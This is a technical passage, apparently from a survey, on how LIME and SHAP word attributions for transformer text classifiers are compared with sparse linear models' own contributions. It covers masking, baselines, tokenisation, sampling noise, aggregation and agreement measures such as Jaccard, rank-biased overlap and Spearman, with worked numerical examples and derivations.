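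KernelSHAP gives nearly empty versions of a text much more weight than LIME does. For a ten-word text, KernelSHAP gives a total weight of 1.0 to the versions that keep nine words, 1.0 to those that keep one, and 0.36 to those that keep five. LIME draws each size equally often and weights a version 0.98 if it keeps nine words, 0.02 if it keeps one, and 0.50 if it keeps five. A word's KernelSHAP score therefore depends heavily on how the word affects the prediction when almost all the other words are removed, which has little influence on its LIME score.

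For transformers, people often use Partition SHAP, which masks groups of tokens instead of arbitrary subsets. It first arranges the text as a tree, splitting the whole text into two parts, each part into two smaller parts, and so on down to single tokens. It treats the two largest parts as players and divides the output between them, as in the "not good" calculation. It then divides each part's share between its two halves, averaging over model runs in which the rest of the text is present and runs in which it is masked. Game theorists call the results Owen values. According to SHAP's documentation, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced, so 100 tokens need on the order of 10,000 runs.

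Users often reduce the maximum number of runs. If the program reaches this limit before it has divided every group, it shares each undivided group's credit among its tokens, according to SHAP's guide *Partition explainer*. A group of three tokens with a total of −0.9 might then show −0.3 for each, even if one of them is "the" and has no effect. The guide describes this as acceptable for text, where it makes sense to credit a continuous passage. But it creates differences unrelated to either classifier when the scores are compared with a sparse model's word list.

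### How to remove a word

Deleting a word makes its neighbours adjacent, which can create a bigram that the original text never contained. Suppose "only" has a weight of zero in the same model. The phrase "not only good" then has log-odds of −0.4 + 1.2 = +0.8, because the bigram "not good" is absent. Deleting "only" leaves "not good", and the log-odds fall to −1.2. An explainer that deletes words will therefore assign high importance to "only".

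The next table compares the Shapley values under deletion with those from a method that puts a meaningless placeholder in the word's position.

| Word | Contribution in the model | Shapley value with deletion | Shapley value with a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.4 | −0.73 | −0.4 |
| only | 0.0 | +0.67 | 0.0 |
| good | +1.2 | +0.87 | +1.2 |

The model would give the phrase a much lower score without "only", so +0.67 correctly reflects the effect of deleting the word. But "only" contributes nothing to the score of the actual phrase, so anyone who compared the two lists would wrongly conclude that SHAP's explanation of the model was wrong.

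LIME deletes words by default. Its documentation advises switching this off for classifiers that use word order, such as those with bigrams. LIME then replaces each removed word with the string "UNKWORDZ" and scores every position separately. This string works well as a placeholder because a logistic regression has no term for it. According to its documentation, SHAP replaces a removed word with the tokenizer's mask token if there is one, and with three dots otherwise. The three dots don't keep words apart in a standard scikit-learn model. Scikit-learn ignores punctuation when it splits a text into words, so "not ... good" still produces the bigram "not good", just as deletion does.

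With transformers, no replacement is clearly neutral. BERT learned its mask token in its original training, when it was trained to predict hidden words, but fine-tuning normally uses complete reviews, so a half-masked review is unlike anything the classifier learned to label. Deleting half the words usually leaves the review ungrammatical. The tokenizer splits "UNKWORDZ" into fragments that have their own vectors, so it isn't a blank either. LIME in the Python library ferret can either mask or remove words, and it masks them by default. SHAP can also replace a run of masked tokens with a single mask, which hides how many words are missing.

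### The baseline and the output scale

SHAP scores divide up the difference between the output and the baseline, so they depend on the baseline. Lundberg and Lee define the baseline as the average output when no features are known. When only some features are known, they average the output over the possible values of the others. They simplify this by assuming that features are independent, and then by replacing each unknown feature with its average. These definitions suit tables of numbers, but for text, SHAP's standard program runs the classifier on one copy with the unknown words masked instead of averaging. The baseline is therefore the output for a fully masked text.

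In a logistic regression with presence features, SHAP attributions are raw contributions if the baseline is the empty text and centred contributions if it is the average text. A transformer's output for a fully masked text could be anything. In the first section, the SHAP attributions for "entirely predictable and lacks energy" add up to −3.1, and the transformer's 5% probability is a log-odds of −2.9. The baseline must therefore be about +0.2, which means that the transformer's output for a review with no words is slightly positive. With a baseline of −1 and the same prediction, the attributions for the five words would have added up to −1.9.

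LIME explains probabilities by default. SHAP explains whatever number the user's function returns, which may be a probability or a log-odds. On the probability scale, the prediction for "not good" falls from a baseline of 50% to 23%, and the Shapley values are −0.32 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". The signs are the same as before, and the ratio is roughly the same.

The choice between probabilities and log-odds matters more when predictions are very confident. A word that contributes −1.5 to the log-odds lowers the probability from 50% to 18% in an otherwise neutral review. In a review with a log-odds of +5 without the word, it lowers the probability only from 99.3% to 97.1%. The word's exact contribution is the same in both reviews, but an explainer that works with probabilities will give it a much smaller score in the second. The explainer should therefore use log-odds when its scores are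 compared with a sparse model's contributions.

Even programs that implement the same method can have different default settings. By default, LIME in the Python library Interpreto explains logits, which are a classifier's scores before it converts them to probabilities. Interpreto also uses 100 altered texts by default, while the original LIME program uses 5,000. Reporting only that LIME was used is therefore not enough for someone else to reproduce a result.

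### Tokens and words

When a transformer's tokenizer splits a word into fragments, SHAP scores each fragment. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), a comparison of transformers that detect biased news sentences, sums these scores to get one score per word, which leaves the sentence's total unchanged.

The result can still differ from the score the word would get as a single unit. Suppose a tokenizer splits "riveting" into "rivet" and "ing", and the classifier's log-odds fall by 3 only when the input contains the complete phrase "hardly riveting". Each of the three tokens has a Shapley value of −1, so "riveting" gets −2 in total and "hardly" gets −1. If the units are whole words, each gets −1.5, so the split shifts some of the attribution from "hardly" to "riveting".

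Partition SHAP avoids this if its tree keeps the fragments of a word together, because it first assigns credit to the group as a unit. Another solution is to make whole words the units from the start. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* does this with a simple tokenizer that splits text at spaces and punctuation. The transformer still uses its own tokenizer, but SHAP never masks only part of a word. This makes the output easier to compare with unigram contributions, though a sparse model with bigrams still has terms that belong to two words.

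### Samples and random seeds

LIME and KernelSHAP both alter the text at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) ran KernelSHAP on a BERT model fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, with 200 samples per review. The set of high-scoring words changed substantially with the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. The scores became stable only with more than 2,000 samples, and longer reviews needed more. Disagreement between a transformer's SHAP scores and a sparse model could therefore come from the seed alone. Running the explainer twice with different seeds and comparing the scores would show how much they vary.

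Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but not more accurate. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a separate model that learns to predict Shapley values directly, without sampling for each new text. This is much faster and gives stable scores, but the predictions are still estimates and depend on the quality of the Shapley values the model learned from.

For LIME, Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows. The number of samples their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words multiplies it by 512. This is a worst-case guarantee, and they found that the default of 5,000 samples worked well on reviews with about 30 distinct words. They say the guarantee weakens for long texts and narrow bandwidths.

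Experiments in *GLIME* (2023) also suggest that a narrow bandwidth makes LIME less stable. LIME was more stable without its weighting, and the difference was largest at narrow bandwidths. Removing the ridge penalty helped only a little. With text, if ν is 0.1, a version that has lost half its words has a weight of about 0.01, so a large part of the 5,000 samples barely affects the fit. With a narrow bandwidth, LIME describes the classifier's behaviour close to the original text, but from much less data.

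### From single texts to a whole corpus

A global ranking requires a rule for combining the scores from single texts. The most common rule is to average a word's absolute attribution over all the texts, which *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning* (2023) describes as the default in the SHAP package. This favours frequent words, because a word normally gets no attribution in a text that doesn't contain it. Averaging only over the texts that contain the word removes this effect of frequency.

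In *TopEx*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023) score a word by adding up its absolute Shapley values over the corpus and multiplying the total by a factor that the user chooses. A factor of 1 keeps the influence of word frequency, while a factor of one divided by the number of occurrences removes it by averaging. In their example, "tasty" scores 0.73 and 1.29 in two places, so its average is 1.01. They used the average to compare DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, with GPT-2.

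LIME has its own procedure, submodular pick, which selects a few texts for a person to read. The program first explains every text and gives each word j the importance

Iⱼ = √(Σ |wᵢⱼ|),

where wᵢⱼ is the coefficient of word j in text i. It then chooses the text whose explanation covers the greatest total importance, then the text that adds the most importance from words not yet covered, and so on. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, people who saw texts chosen this way were better at identifying which of two classifiers would work on new data than people who saw random texts.

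The words "bad" and "excruciating" in the first section show the effect of frequency. Suppose there are 10,000 reviews and an explainer returns each word's exact contribution.

| | bad | excruciating |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contain the word | 1,000 | 10 |
| Attribution in each of them | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| Mean absolute value over all reviews | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| Mean absolute value over reviews with the word | 0.8 | 3.0 |
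| Importance in submodular pick | 28.3 | 5.5 |

"Bad" is 27 times as important as "excruciating" by the average over all reviews, but only five times as important in submodular pick. The square root in submodular pick keeps the words in the same order but reduces the advantage of frequent ones, so a text with several rare but strong words has a better chance of selection. Averaging only over the reviews that contain each word reverses the order, but the average for "excruciating" comes from only ten reviews. With this kind of average, a single odd prediction can put a name or a typing error at the top of a ranking.

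Because LIME's lists are short, a word that never reaches the top ten has a score of zero in every explanation, even if it has a small effect in thousands of texts. *NormLime* (2019) proposes averaging a feature's scores only over the explanations that include it. For text, a word that reaches the top ten in five out of 500 reviews would get its importance from those five, where its effect was unusually large. *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2020) adds up each word's LIME scores. It also calculates the correlation between its own method's importance scores and word frequency, which is a useful check for any global ranking.

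Absolute values hide the direction of an effect. If "energy" has an attribution of +0.6 in half the reviews that contain it and −0.6 in the other half, its signed average is zero and its absolute average is 0.6. The absolute average shows that the classifier uses the word, but not that the word's effect changes direction. The same problem can occur within a text when a word appears twice. Havaldar and colleagues describe an alternative that adds up the signed scores within each text before taking absolute values, so that each text's scores still sum to the right total.

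Averaging absolute scores also makes random error look like importance. Suppose "the" has no effect, but sampling gives it scores that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its average absolute score is then about 0.04. If "the" occurs in nearly every review, it ranks far above "excruciating" at 0.003, and using more reviews does not help because the errors never cancel. Taking more samples per review would help, but it requires more compute. With 5,000 samples per review, LIME already needs 125 million runs of the classifier to explain the 25,000 IMDb test reviews. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) identifies both noise and compute as obstacles, and addresses them for Anchors, a related explainer, with a statistical model of which occurrences of a word matter.

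A global comparison must also apply the same rule to the sparse model. InterpretML averages an EBM's centred contributions, including those of absent words, whereas SHAP with masking gives absent words no score. In the previous section's example, SHAP with masking would therefore rank "film" above "dull", while the same model's centred contributions rank "dull" first.

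## How agreement between two explanations is measured

Studies of agreement usually reduce two lists of word scores to a single number. This number means little unless both lists cover the same words, for the same class and on the same scale. Interpreting it also requires two baselines, the agreement between random lists and the agreement between two runs of the same explanation method on the same input.

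### Matching the two lists

A transformer's tokenizer and a sparse model's word splitter often split a text in different places. Lai and colleagues match the pieces by recording which characters each one covers. A word gets the full score of every fragment inside it, plus a proportional share of the score of any fragment that crosses its edge. For example, the Python library spaCy splits "don't" into "do" and "n't", while BERT splits it into "don", an apostrophe and "t". Suppose BERT's three fragments score −0.3, 0.0 and −0.6. "Do" covers two of the three letters in "don", so it gets −0.2. "N't" gets the remaining −0.1 plus the 0.0 and −0.6, which makes −0.7. The total is still −0.9, but dividing a fragment's score evenly among its letters is arbitrary.

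Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, average the scores of a word's fragments instead of adding them. A word in four fragments then gets a quarter of the score that adding would give it. This lowers rare words in the ranking, because tokenizers split them most. SHAP can also give a repeated word a separate score for each occurrence. A logistic regression with presence features has one contribution per word, however often the word occurs, so the SHAP scores have to be added up before the two explanations are compared.

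Bigrams are harder to handle because each one's contribution belongs to two words. In the "not good" model, the weights are −0.4 for "not", +1.2 for "good" and −2.0 for the bigram. The table shows the results of five rules for turning these weights into one score per word.

| What happens to the bigram's −2.0 | not | good | Sum | What the rule loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half goes to each word | −1.4 | +0.2 | −1.2 | The fact that the effect needs both words |
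| Each word gets a share in proportion to the size of its own contribution | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.2 | The same, and it fails if neither word has a term |
| Each word gets all of it | −2.4 | −0.8 | −3.2 | The correct total |
| Neither word gets any | −0.4 | +1.2 | +0.8 | The reason for the negative label |
| Half goes to each word, and terms against the predicted label count as zero | −1.4 | −1.0 | −2.4 | The evidence for the other label |

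The last rule follows the one Bogaert and colleagues use for a logistic regression over 19 textual features, such as verbs and negation words. "Good" is positive under two of the rules and negative under the other three. None of the rules is correct, because the model never divides the bigram's weight. Splitting the weight equally matches SHAP with a placeholder, but not LIME, which gave −1.7 and −0.1 at its default bandwidth.

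Another option is to keep the bigram whole and add the explainer's scores for its two words. This gives the correct total of −1.2 for SHAP, but still −1.8 for LIME. However, overlapping bigrams must then be merged. "Not very" and "very good" become the single unit "not very good", so the comparison can no longer show which of the three words mattered.

The signs in two lists can be compared only if both lists explain the same class. A contribution of −1.5 towards "positive" is +1.5 towards "negative", so explaining each model's own predicted label would reverse the signs wherever the two models disagree. The output scale also has to match. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) gave LIME and SHAP a function that returns log-odds. Lai and colleagues used a linear classifier that returned only labels, so they gave LIME 0.999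 for one label and 0.001 for the other. LIME could therefore detect a word's effect only when removing words changed the label.

The sparse model's contributions have to be raw or centred, whichever matches SHAP's baseline. Centred contributions also cover words that are not in the document. LIME and masked-text SHAP don't score those words, so the comparison has to leave them out, but a study can still report their total contribution to the log-odds.

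### One pair of lists, eight measures

Take a review with 20 different words. Seven of them have the following scores, which are invented, as is the review.

| Word | Contribution in the sparse model | Position | SHAP attribution for the transformer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predictable | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 3 |
| lacks | −1.1 | 2 | −1.7 | 1 |
| dull | −0.9 | 3 | −0.2 | 6 |
| charming | +0.6 | 4 | +0.1 | 7 |
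| energy | +0.4 | 5 | −0.8 | 2 |
| never | −0.2 | 6 | −0.3 | 5 |
| plot | −0.1 | 7 | −0.4 | 4 |

Positions go by absolute size. The two top-five lists share "predictable", "lacks" and "energy".

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked data scientists what they regard as disagreement, then defined several measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Their "feature agreement" is the top-k overlap in the next table, where s is the number of words that two lists of length k share. The Spearman, Kendall and cosine rows use all seven words.

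| Measure | Formula | Result | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | s / k | 0.60 | Order, sign and size |
| Jaccard similarity | s / (2k − s) | 0.43 | Order, sign and size |
| Sign agreement | shared words with the same sign / k | 0.40 | Order and size |
| Rank agreement | shared words in the same position / k | 0.00 | Sign, size and how far a word moved |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) | 0.25 | Size, and whether a change is at the top or the bottom |
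| Kendall correlation | (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2) | 0.14 | The same as Spearman |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | (1 − p) Σ p^(m−1) A_m | 0.43 | Sign and size |
| Cosine similarity | Σab / √(Σa² Σb²) | 0.59 | The overall scale of each list |

In the Spearman formula, n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two positions. In the Kendall formula, C is the number of word pairs in the same order in both lists, here 12 of 21, and D is the number of remaining pairs, here nine. Both correlations run from −1 to 1. Neither reflects signs here, because the words are ranked by absolute value. Ranking them from most negative to most positive would raise Spearman to 0.43.

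*A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduces rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that share only some items and whose top positions matter most. RBO is a weighted sum of A_m, the share of words that the lists have in common in their first m positions. p controls how quickly the weights fall. The first position has a tenth of the total weight at p = 0.9 and half at p = 0.5. The sum has infinitely many terms, so two identical five-word lists would reach only 0.41 at p = 0.9, and the table divides by this maximum. Another convention assumes that A_m keeps its last value indefinitely, which gives 0.53 for the two lists in the table. Using p = 0.5 lowers the table's result to 0.27, because the two lists have different words in first position.

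In cosine similarity, a and b are the scores in the two lists. Large scores dominate the result. The word "lacks" alone contributes 1.87 of the 2.64 in the numerator. Cosine similarity can also be high when the two lists rank features in opposite order. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues give an example in which the true contributions of three features are 0.32, 0.20 and 0.42, and an explanation returns 0.21, 0.30 and 0.12. The cosine similarity is about 0.8, but the Spearman correlation is −1. In their experiments, the choice of measure also changed which explainer appeared most accurate.

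In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared LIME's explanations for a description of symptoms before and after small changes, such as replacing "vomit" with "puked". The similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure. The lowest figure came from what they call Kendall's tau distance, but their formula counts the positions where the lists have different words, which is closer to rank agreement. A study therefore has to give its formula as well as the name of the measure.

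All the measures in the table treat "predictable" and "formulaic" as unrelated words, so two models that rely on different near-synonyms appear to disagree. Burger and colleagues propose giving partial credit for synonyms, which seems reasonable when the question is whether two models use similar evidence. In a recovery test, partial credit would hide errors, because the explainer is supposed to name the exact terms.

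### What random lists would score

Two random lists of k words from a text with n different words share k²/n words on average. With n = 20 and k = 5, that is 1.25 words, and the average Jaccard similarity is 0.15. About 7% of random pairs share at least three words, which is enough to reach the 0.43 in the example, so that score is not very strong evidence of agreement for a single review. With n = 100 and the same k, the average similarity is 0.03, and fewer than one random pair in a thousand would reach 0.43.

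Short texts therefore inflate agreement, and LIME's default of ten words makes this worse. In a 20-word text, two random ten-word lists have a Jaccard similarity of about a third. Lai and colleagues plot a random baseline, averaged over 100 draws, next to their results. They also use at most five words for film-review sentences, which average 20 tokens, and up to ten for Yelp reviews, which average 135.

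The chance level also changes with the unit of comparison. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared six explainers on a DistilBERT model, first by tokens and then by short phrases such as "the ships". A phrase counted as selected if an explainer picked any token in it, so two explainers no longer disagreed if one picked "the" and the other picked "ships". Their measure, agreement@k, takes every word that at least one explainer selected and averages the share of explainers that selected it. For two explainers this equals (1 + Jaccard)/2, so total disagreement scores 0.5.

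Average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases, with Jaccard similarities of 0.22 and 0.38. Random selections scored 0.54 and 0.57, with Jaccard similarities of 0.08 and 0.14. Using phrases improved agreement, but more than a third of the gain came from the higher chance level. These chance levels are probably too low, because they assume four selected tokens per text and the explainers often selected more.

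Kamp and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They shuffled each explainer's scores within a text and measured how well the original scores agreed with the shuffled ones. Shuffling keeps the number and size of the scores and removes only their connection to the words. LIME and Partition SHAP agreed with each other more than either agreed with its own shuffled scores (0.78 against 0.56 and 0.57). Two explainers that use the network's gradients often agreed with the others no more than with their own shuffled scores.

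### The choice of k, ties and zeros

In the example, Jaccard similarity is 0.00, 0.33, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.43 for k = 1 to 5. A study that reported only one value of k could therefore find anything from no agreement to 0.50, depending on which k it used. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found that agreement generally rises as k approaches the length of the sentence, where it has to be perfect.

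One proposal is to choose k separately for each text and explainer. A token counts as important if its score is above the text's average and higher than the scores of both its neighbours. This rule selected 4.5 tokens on average for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradient, a gradient-based explainer, while human annotators highlighted about four words. The rule avoids an arbitrary cut between two nearly equal scores, but it can never select two adjacent words, so it would select at most one word of "lacks energy". Plotting agreement for several values of k is simpler and shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of k.

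Sparse explanations contain many zeros, because a sparse model has no term for most words and LIME scores only the words on its list. If k is larger than the number of non-zero scores, the program fills the rest of the top-k list with arbitrary words. Suppose two explanations each have three words with non-zero scores, with none in common, and k is 5. If the program fills both lists with the first two words of the text, those two words alone give the lists a Jaccard similarity of 0.25.

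Corsi and Urbano found the same problem in search-engine rankings (*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, 2024). Breaking ties in a fixed order inflates similarity, because tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. Breaking them at random adds noise. They adapt two corrections from statistics to RBO. The first averages over every possible order of the tied items. It is meant for comparisons with a reference ranking, so it suits a recovery test. The second adjusts for the information lost to ties when neither ranking is the reference, as in a cross-model comparison.

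Zeros affect Spearman correlation even more. Suppose the other 13 words of the example review score zero in both lists. Including them raises Spearman from 0.25 to 0.96, because both lists give those 13 words the same score. If those words have tiny random scores instead, Spearman is 0.69 on average, and it would be only 0.73 if the lists agreed perfectly on the seven important words. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues warn that the random order of unimportant features can distort rank correlations.

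Calculating the correlation only over words in either top-k list avoids this, as in the seven-word example. But random lists then have a negative correlation on average, because any word in only one list ranks high in one explanation and low in the other. The chance level therefore has to be estimated from shuffled scores rather than assumed to be zero.

### How well an explanation agrees with itself

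Perfect agreement is not a realistic target if an explanation changes each time someone produces it. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on images of documents, measures this by explaining the same input R times and averaging the Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs:

consistency = [2 / (R(R − 1))] Σ ρ(run a, run b).

The same formula works for word scores and any of the other measures. Burger and colleagues found that their strictest measure was useless for detecting the effect of changed wording, because LIME's random sampling alone could make two explanations look different.

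SHAP can have the same problem. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly explained the same predictions of the same models. On a credit dataset with only ten features, the top feature for a neural network's predictions differed in 43% of pairs of runs. But the distance between the full lists of scores was small, so measuring only distance would have made the explanations look stable. Small changes can reorder features with similar scores. These results come from tabular data, where SHAP fills in missing features from a random sample of rows. Masked-text SHAP does not sample rows, but KernelSHAP still samples which words to mask.

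Stable explanations can still be inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues made SHAP much more repeatable by condensing the sample of rows into clusters, but the top three features then often differed from those SHAP found with the full training data.

When explanations come from different models, differences between the models can also lower agreement. Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French transformer, 200 times to separate news from opinion articles, changing only the random seed. Their explainer used no random sampling, so any variation in the explanations came from training. Among the 100 most accurate models, the explanations correlated at only 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for another, although all the models gave the same label. These correlations cover just two texts of about 50 tokens. Their logistic regression gave identical explanations each time they retrained it on the same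 data, but its accuracy was 89%, against 95–97% for those 100 transformers.

How much the seed matters depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, compared each model's explanation with the average explanation of the others. The correlation was almost perfect when every sentence contained either "John" or "James" and the name determined the label. When they replaced "James" with random words, the correlation fell to about 0.7 for that class, which no longer had a distinctive word to highlight. Averaging reduces noise, so a correlation of 0.7 with the average corresponds to about 0.5 between two individual models.

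*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports milder variation for DistilBERT fine-tuned on short film reviews with five seeds. The order of importance was unstable for 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring tokens. The importance scores come from attention weights, so they are only indirect evidence about LIME or SHAP.

A logistic regression that comes out identical when retrained can still change if the data or the penalty changes. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to recognise tumours from gene activity. Models with strong and weak L2 penalties differed in accuracy by 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. Bensmail also rebuilt a published method for finding disease markers and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. None of the 50 genes in the averaged list was in the top 50 of all 20 refits. N-gram models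 also have thousands of correlated features, so their top-ranked n-grams could be similarly unstable.

These variations put a ceiling on agreement. If the random errors in two explanations are independent, the correlation to expect is roughly

r = r_true × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r_true is the correlation without the errors, and r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each explanation with its own repeat. Suppose repeated transformer explanations have a correlation of 0.42 and refitted sparse models have one of 0.81. Even if the two kinds of model relied on exactly the same words on average, a single pair of explanations would have an expected correlation of only 0.58. The formula is for ordinary (Pearson) correlation, so it is only a rough guide for rank measures.

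The runs a study needs to repeat depend on its question. In a recovery test, the sparse model is fixed and its contributions are exact, so only the explainer's random seed limits agreement. A general claim about transformers and sparse models also requires several fine-tuned transformers and refits of the sparse model on resampled data.

### Why global agreement can hide local disagreement

Averaging attributions over a corpus can cancel out differences between two models' explanations of individual texts. Suppose a logistic regression gives "dull" −1.0 and "slow" −0.6 in every review that contains both. In 60% of these reviews, the transformer's attributions are −1.4 for "dull" and −0.2 for "slow". In the other 40%, they are −0.4 and −1.2. The transformer's averages are then −1.0 and −0.6, so the global rankings are identical, although the two models rank the words differently in 40% of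 the reviews.

Word frequency can also create global agreement, because averaging over all reviews moves the same common words up both rankings. Word frequencies can differ by a factor of thousands, usually much more than effects do, so the rankings may correlate strongly even if the effects are unrelated. Shuffling the average effects between words while keeping each word's frequency gives a suitable chance level. Averaging each word's effect only over the reviews that contain it also avoids the problem.

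### What a study should report

At a minimum, readers need the following to interpret an agreement score:

- the class, output scale and baseline, and how the explainer removes words;
- the rules for joining fragments, combining repeated words and dividing bigrams;
- the formula of each measure, with at least one that takes account of signs, and results for several values of k;
- the number of non-zero scores per text and the treatment of ties;
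- the score of random or shuffled lists on the same texts;
- the agreement between repeated runs of the explainer and, for cross-model comparisons, between retrained models;
- the spread of scores across texts, with local and global results kept separate.

The repeats can take a long time. One of Hwang and colleagues' configurations took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once, and they ran each configuration five times. A random sample of a few hundred texts would usually be enough to estimate how much the explanations vary.

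## Do LIME and SHAP recover a sparse model's own evidence?

In theory, LIME and SHAP both return the exact contributions of a logistic regression over single words, if its features record only presence or absence and the explainers have suitable settings. In published experiments, results range from near-perfect agreement to negative correlations. Some of the disagreement is error, but much of it arises because the explainer and the model's own list use different baselines for a word's contribution.

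### SHAP on a linear model

Suppose SHAP explains the log-odds b + Σ w_j x_j and replaces each unknown feature with its training average x̄_j. If it knows only the features in the set S, the output is

v(S) = b + Σ_(j in S) w_j x_j + Σ_(j not in S) w_j x̄_j.

When feature i joins S, its term changes from w_i x̄_i to w_i x_i, and every other term stays the same:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = w_i(x_i − x̄_i).

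This difference is the same for every S, so averaging it over all orders of adding the features gives a Shapley value of w_i(x_i − x̄_i), the centred contribution.

The same argument works for curves. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) derives that, for a model that adds up one function per feature, SHAP returns f_i(x_i) − E[f_i(x_i)], where E is the average over the data. The tables of an explainable boosting machine (EBM) already average to zero over the training set, so SHAP should return the table entries for an EBM without pair terms.

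Sampling adds no error here once KernelSHAP has enough different altered versions to solve for all the scores. The output is exactly linear in which features are known, so the regression fits every version perfectly and returns the exact values whatever the random seed. Three other conditions matter more.

First, SHAP has to explain log-odds, because probabilities are not a sum of terms.

Second, SHAP has to average each unknown feature without regard to the known ones. The version of SHAP that infers unknown features from known ones would divide the credit equally between "sci" and "fi", which always occur together, even if the model gave them weights of 1 and 0. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) studies this version and counts such redundancy as a kind of interaction. It proves that SHAP scores preserve everything about a model only if the model has no interactions of any kind.

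Third, the units that SHAP switches on and off must be the model's own features. SHAP can run on the columns of the n-gram table or on the words of the text. The derivation always holds for columns. For words, it holds if each word has one presence feature of its own, but not if the model uses bigrams or TF-IDF values divided by the row's length.

### LIME on a linear text model

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that if a model outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME's coefficient is 1 for that word and 0 for every other word. They also prove that LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. A logistic regression over presence features is a weighted sum of such one-word models, so LIME's coefficient for each word in the text is exactly the word's weight at every bandwidth.

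The results assume a very large number of altered texts and leave out two parts of the standard program. The first is feature selection, which keeps only the top words. The second is the ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients by only about 0.2% with the default 5,000 altered texts, but by roughly 10% with 100.

Many sparse text models use TF-IDF values, and in scikit-learn's default version, the program divides each row by its length. For a linear model over these values, Mardaoui and Garreau find that LIME's coefficient is approximately

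β_j ≈ 1.36 × w_j × x_j,

where x_j is the word's TF-IDF value in the full text. The coefficient is about a third larger than the contribution because deleting words raises the TF-IDF values of the rest, by a factor of about 1.4 if half the words go. The ranking of the words doesn't change, since the factor is the same for all of them.

The formula assumes an infinite bandwidth, no feature selection, many distinct words, and no word that accounts for much of the row's length. The factor of 1.36 is also approximate. Its derivation averages the share of the row that remains after deletion and then takes the inverse square root, but the inverse square root should come before the averaging. For a long text, the correct order gives 1.6 at infinite bandwidth and about 1.3 at the default bandwidth. The second value probably explains a result that Mardaoui and Garreau call surprising. They ran LIME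 100 times with default settings on a text with 29 distinct words, and the coefficients matched 1.36 very well although the theory assumes a much wider bandwidth.

The theory also says how many altered texts guarantee an accurate answer. Leaving out constants, the number has to exceed the larger of two expressions, the first of which is

M² d⁹ e^(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²,

where M is the largest possible output, d the number of distinct words, ν the bandwidth, ε the error one will tolerate and η the probability of exceeding it. At the default ν of 0.25, the exponential alone is about 3 × 10⁶⁹. A text with 30 distinct words would need more than 10⁸⁰ altered copies, so the guarantee cannot help anyone choose a sample size.

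### SHAP on TF-IDF values

If SHAP deletes words from the text, it recovers the terms' contributions in these rows less accurately than LIME does. In scikit-learn's six-text example, two terms with weights of 1 contribute 0.85 and 0.52, but either would contribute 1 if it were alone in the text. The output is therefore 0 with neither term, 1 with either alone and 1.38 with both. Both terms get a Shapley value of 0.69, although one contributes over 60% more than the other.

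In a long text where no single word dominates, the Shapley value of word j works out at roughly

2 w_j x_j − x_j² s,

where s is the sum of all the contributions. Suppose s is 2 and a word has a weight of 0.5 and a TF-IDF value of 0.1. Its contribution is 0.05, but its SHAP score is about 0.08. A word with the same value and a weight of zero gets −0.02, because its presence lowers the values of the words that do count. These scores correctly measure what deletion does, but they differ from the model's list.

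Running SHAP on the TF-IDF columns avoids the problem because it changes each value without changing the others, so the derivation for linear models applies again.

### Why bigrams break the sum over words

The derivation for SHAP works because a feature has the same effect whatever else is known. This is not true of a bigram feature when the units are words. The "not good" model is a sum over three n-grams, but it can't be written as a sum over the two words because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present.

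If a placeholder replaces each removed word, a bigram is present only when both of its words are present. Mardaoui and Garreau give formulas for LIME's coefficients in this case. The table shows the share of an n-gram's weight that each of its words receives in a long text.

| N-gram | SHAP, fully masked baseline | LIME, very wide bandwidth | LIME, default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | 50% | 50% | 63% |
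| Three words | 33% | 30% | 43% |

SHAP's shares always add up to 100%, but at the default bandwidth LIME's add up to 126% for a two-word phrase and 129% for a three-word phrase. In a model with many long n-grams, LIME therefore tends to exaggerate the weight of words in phrases relative to words that have only their own term.

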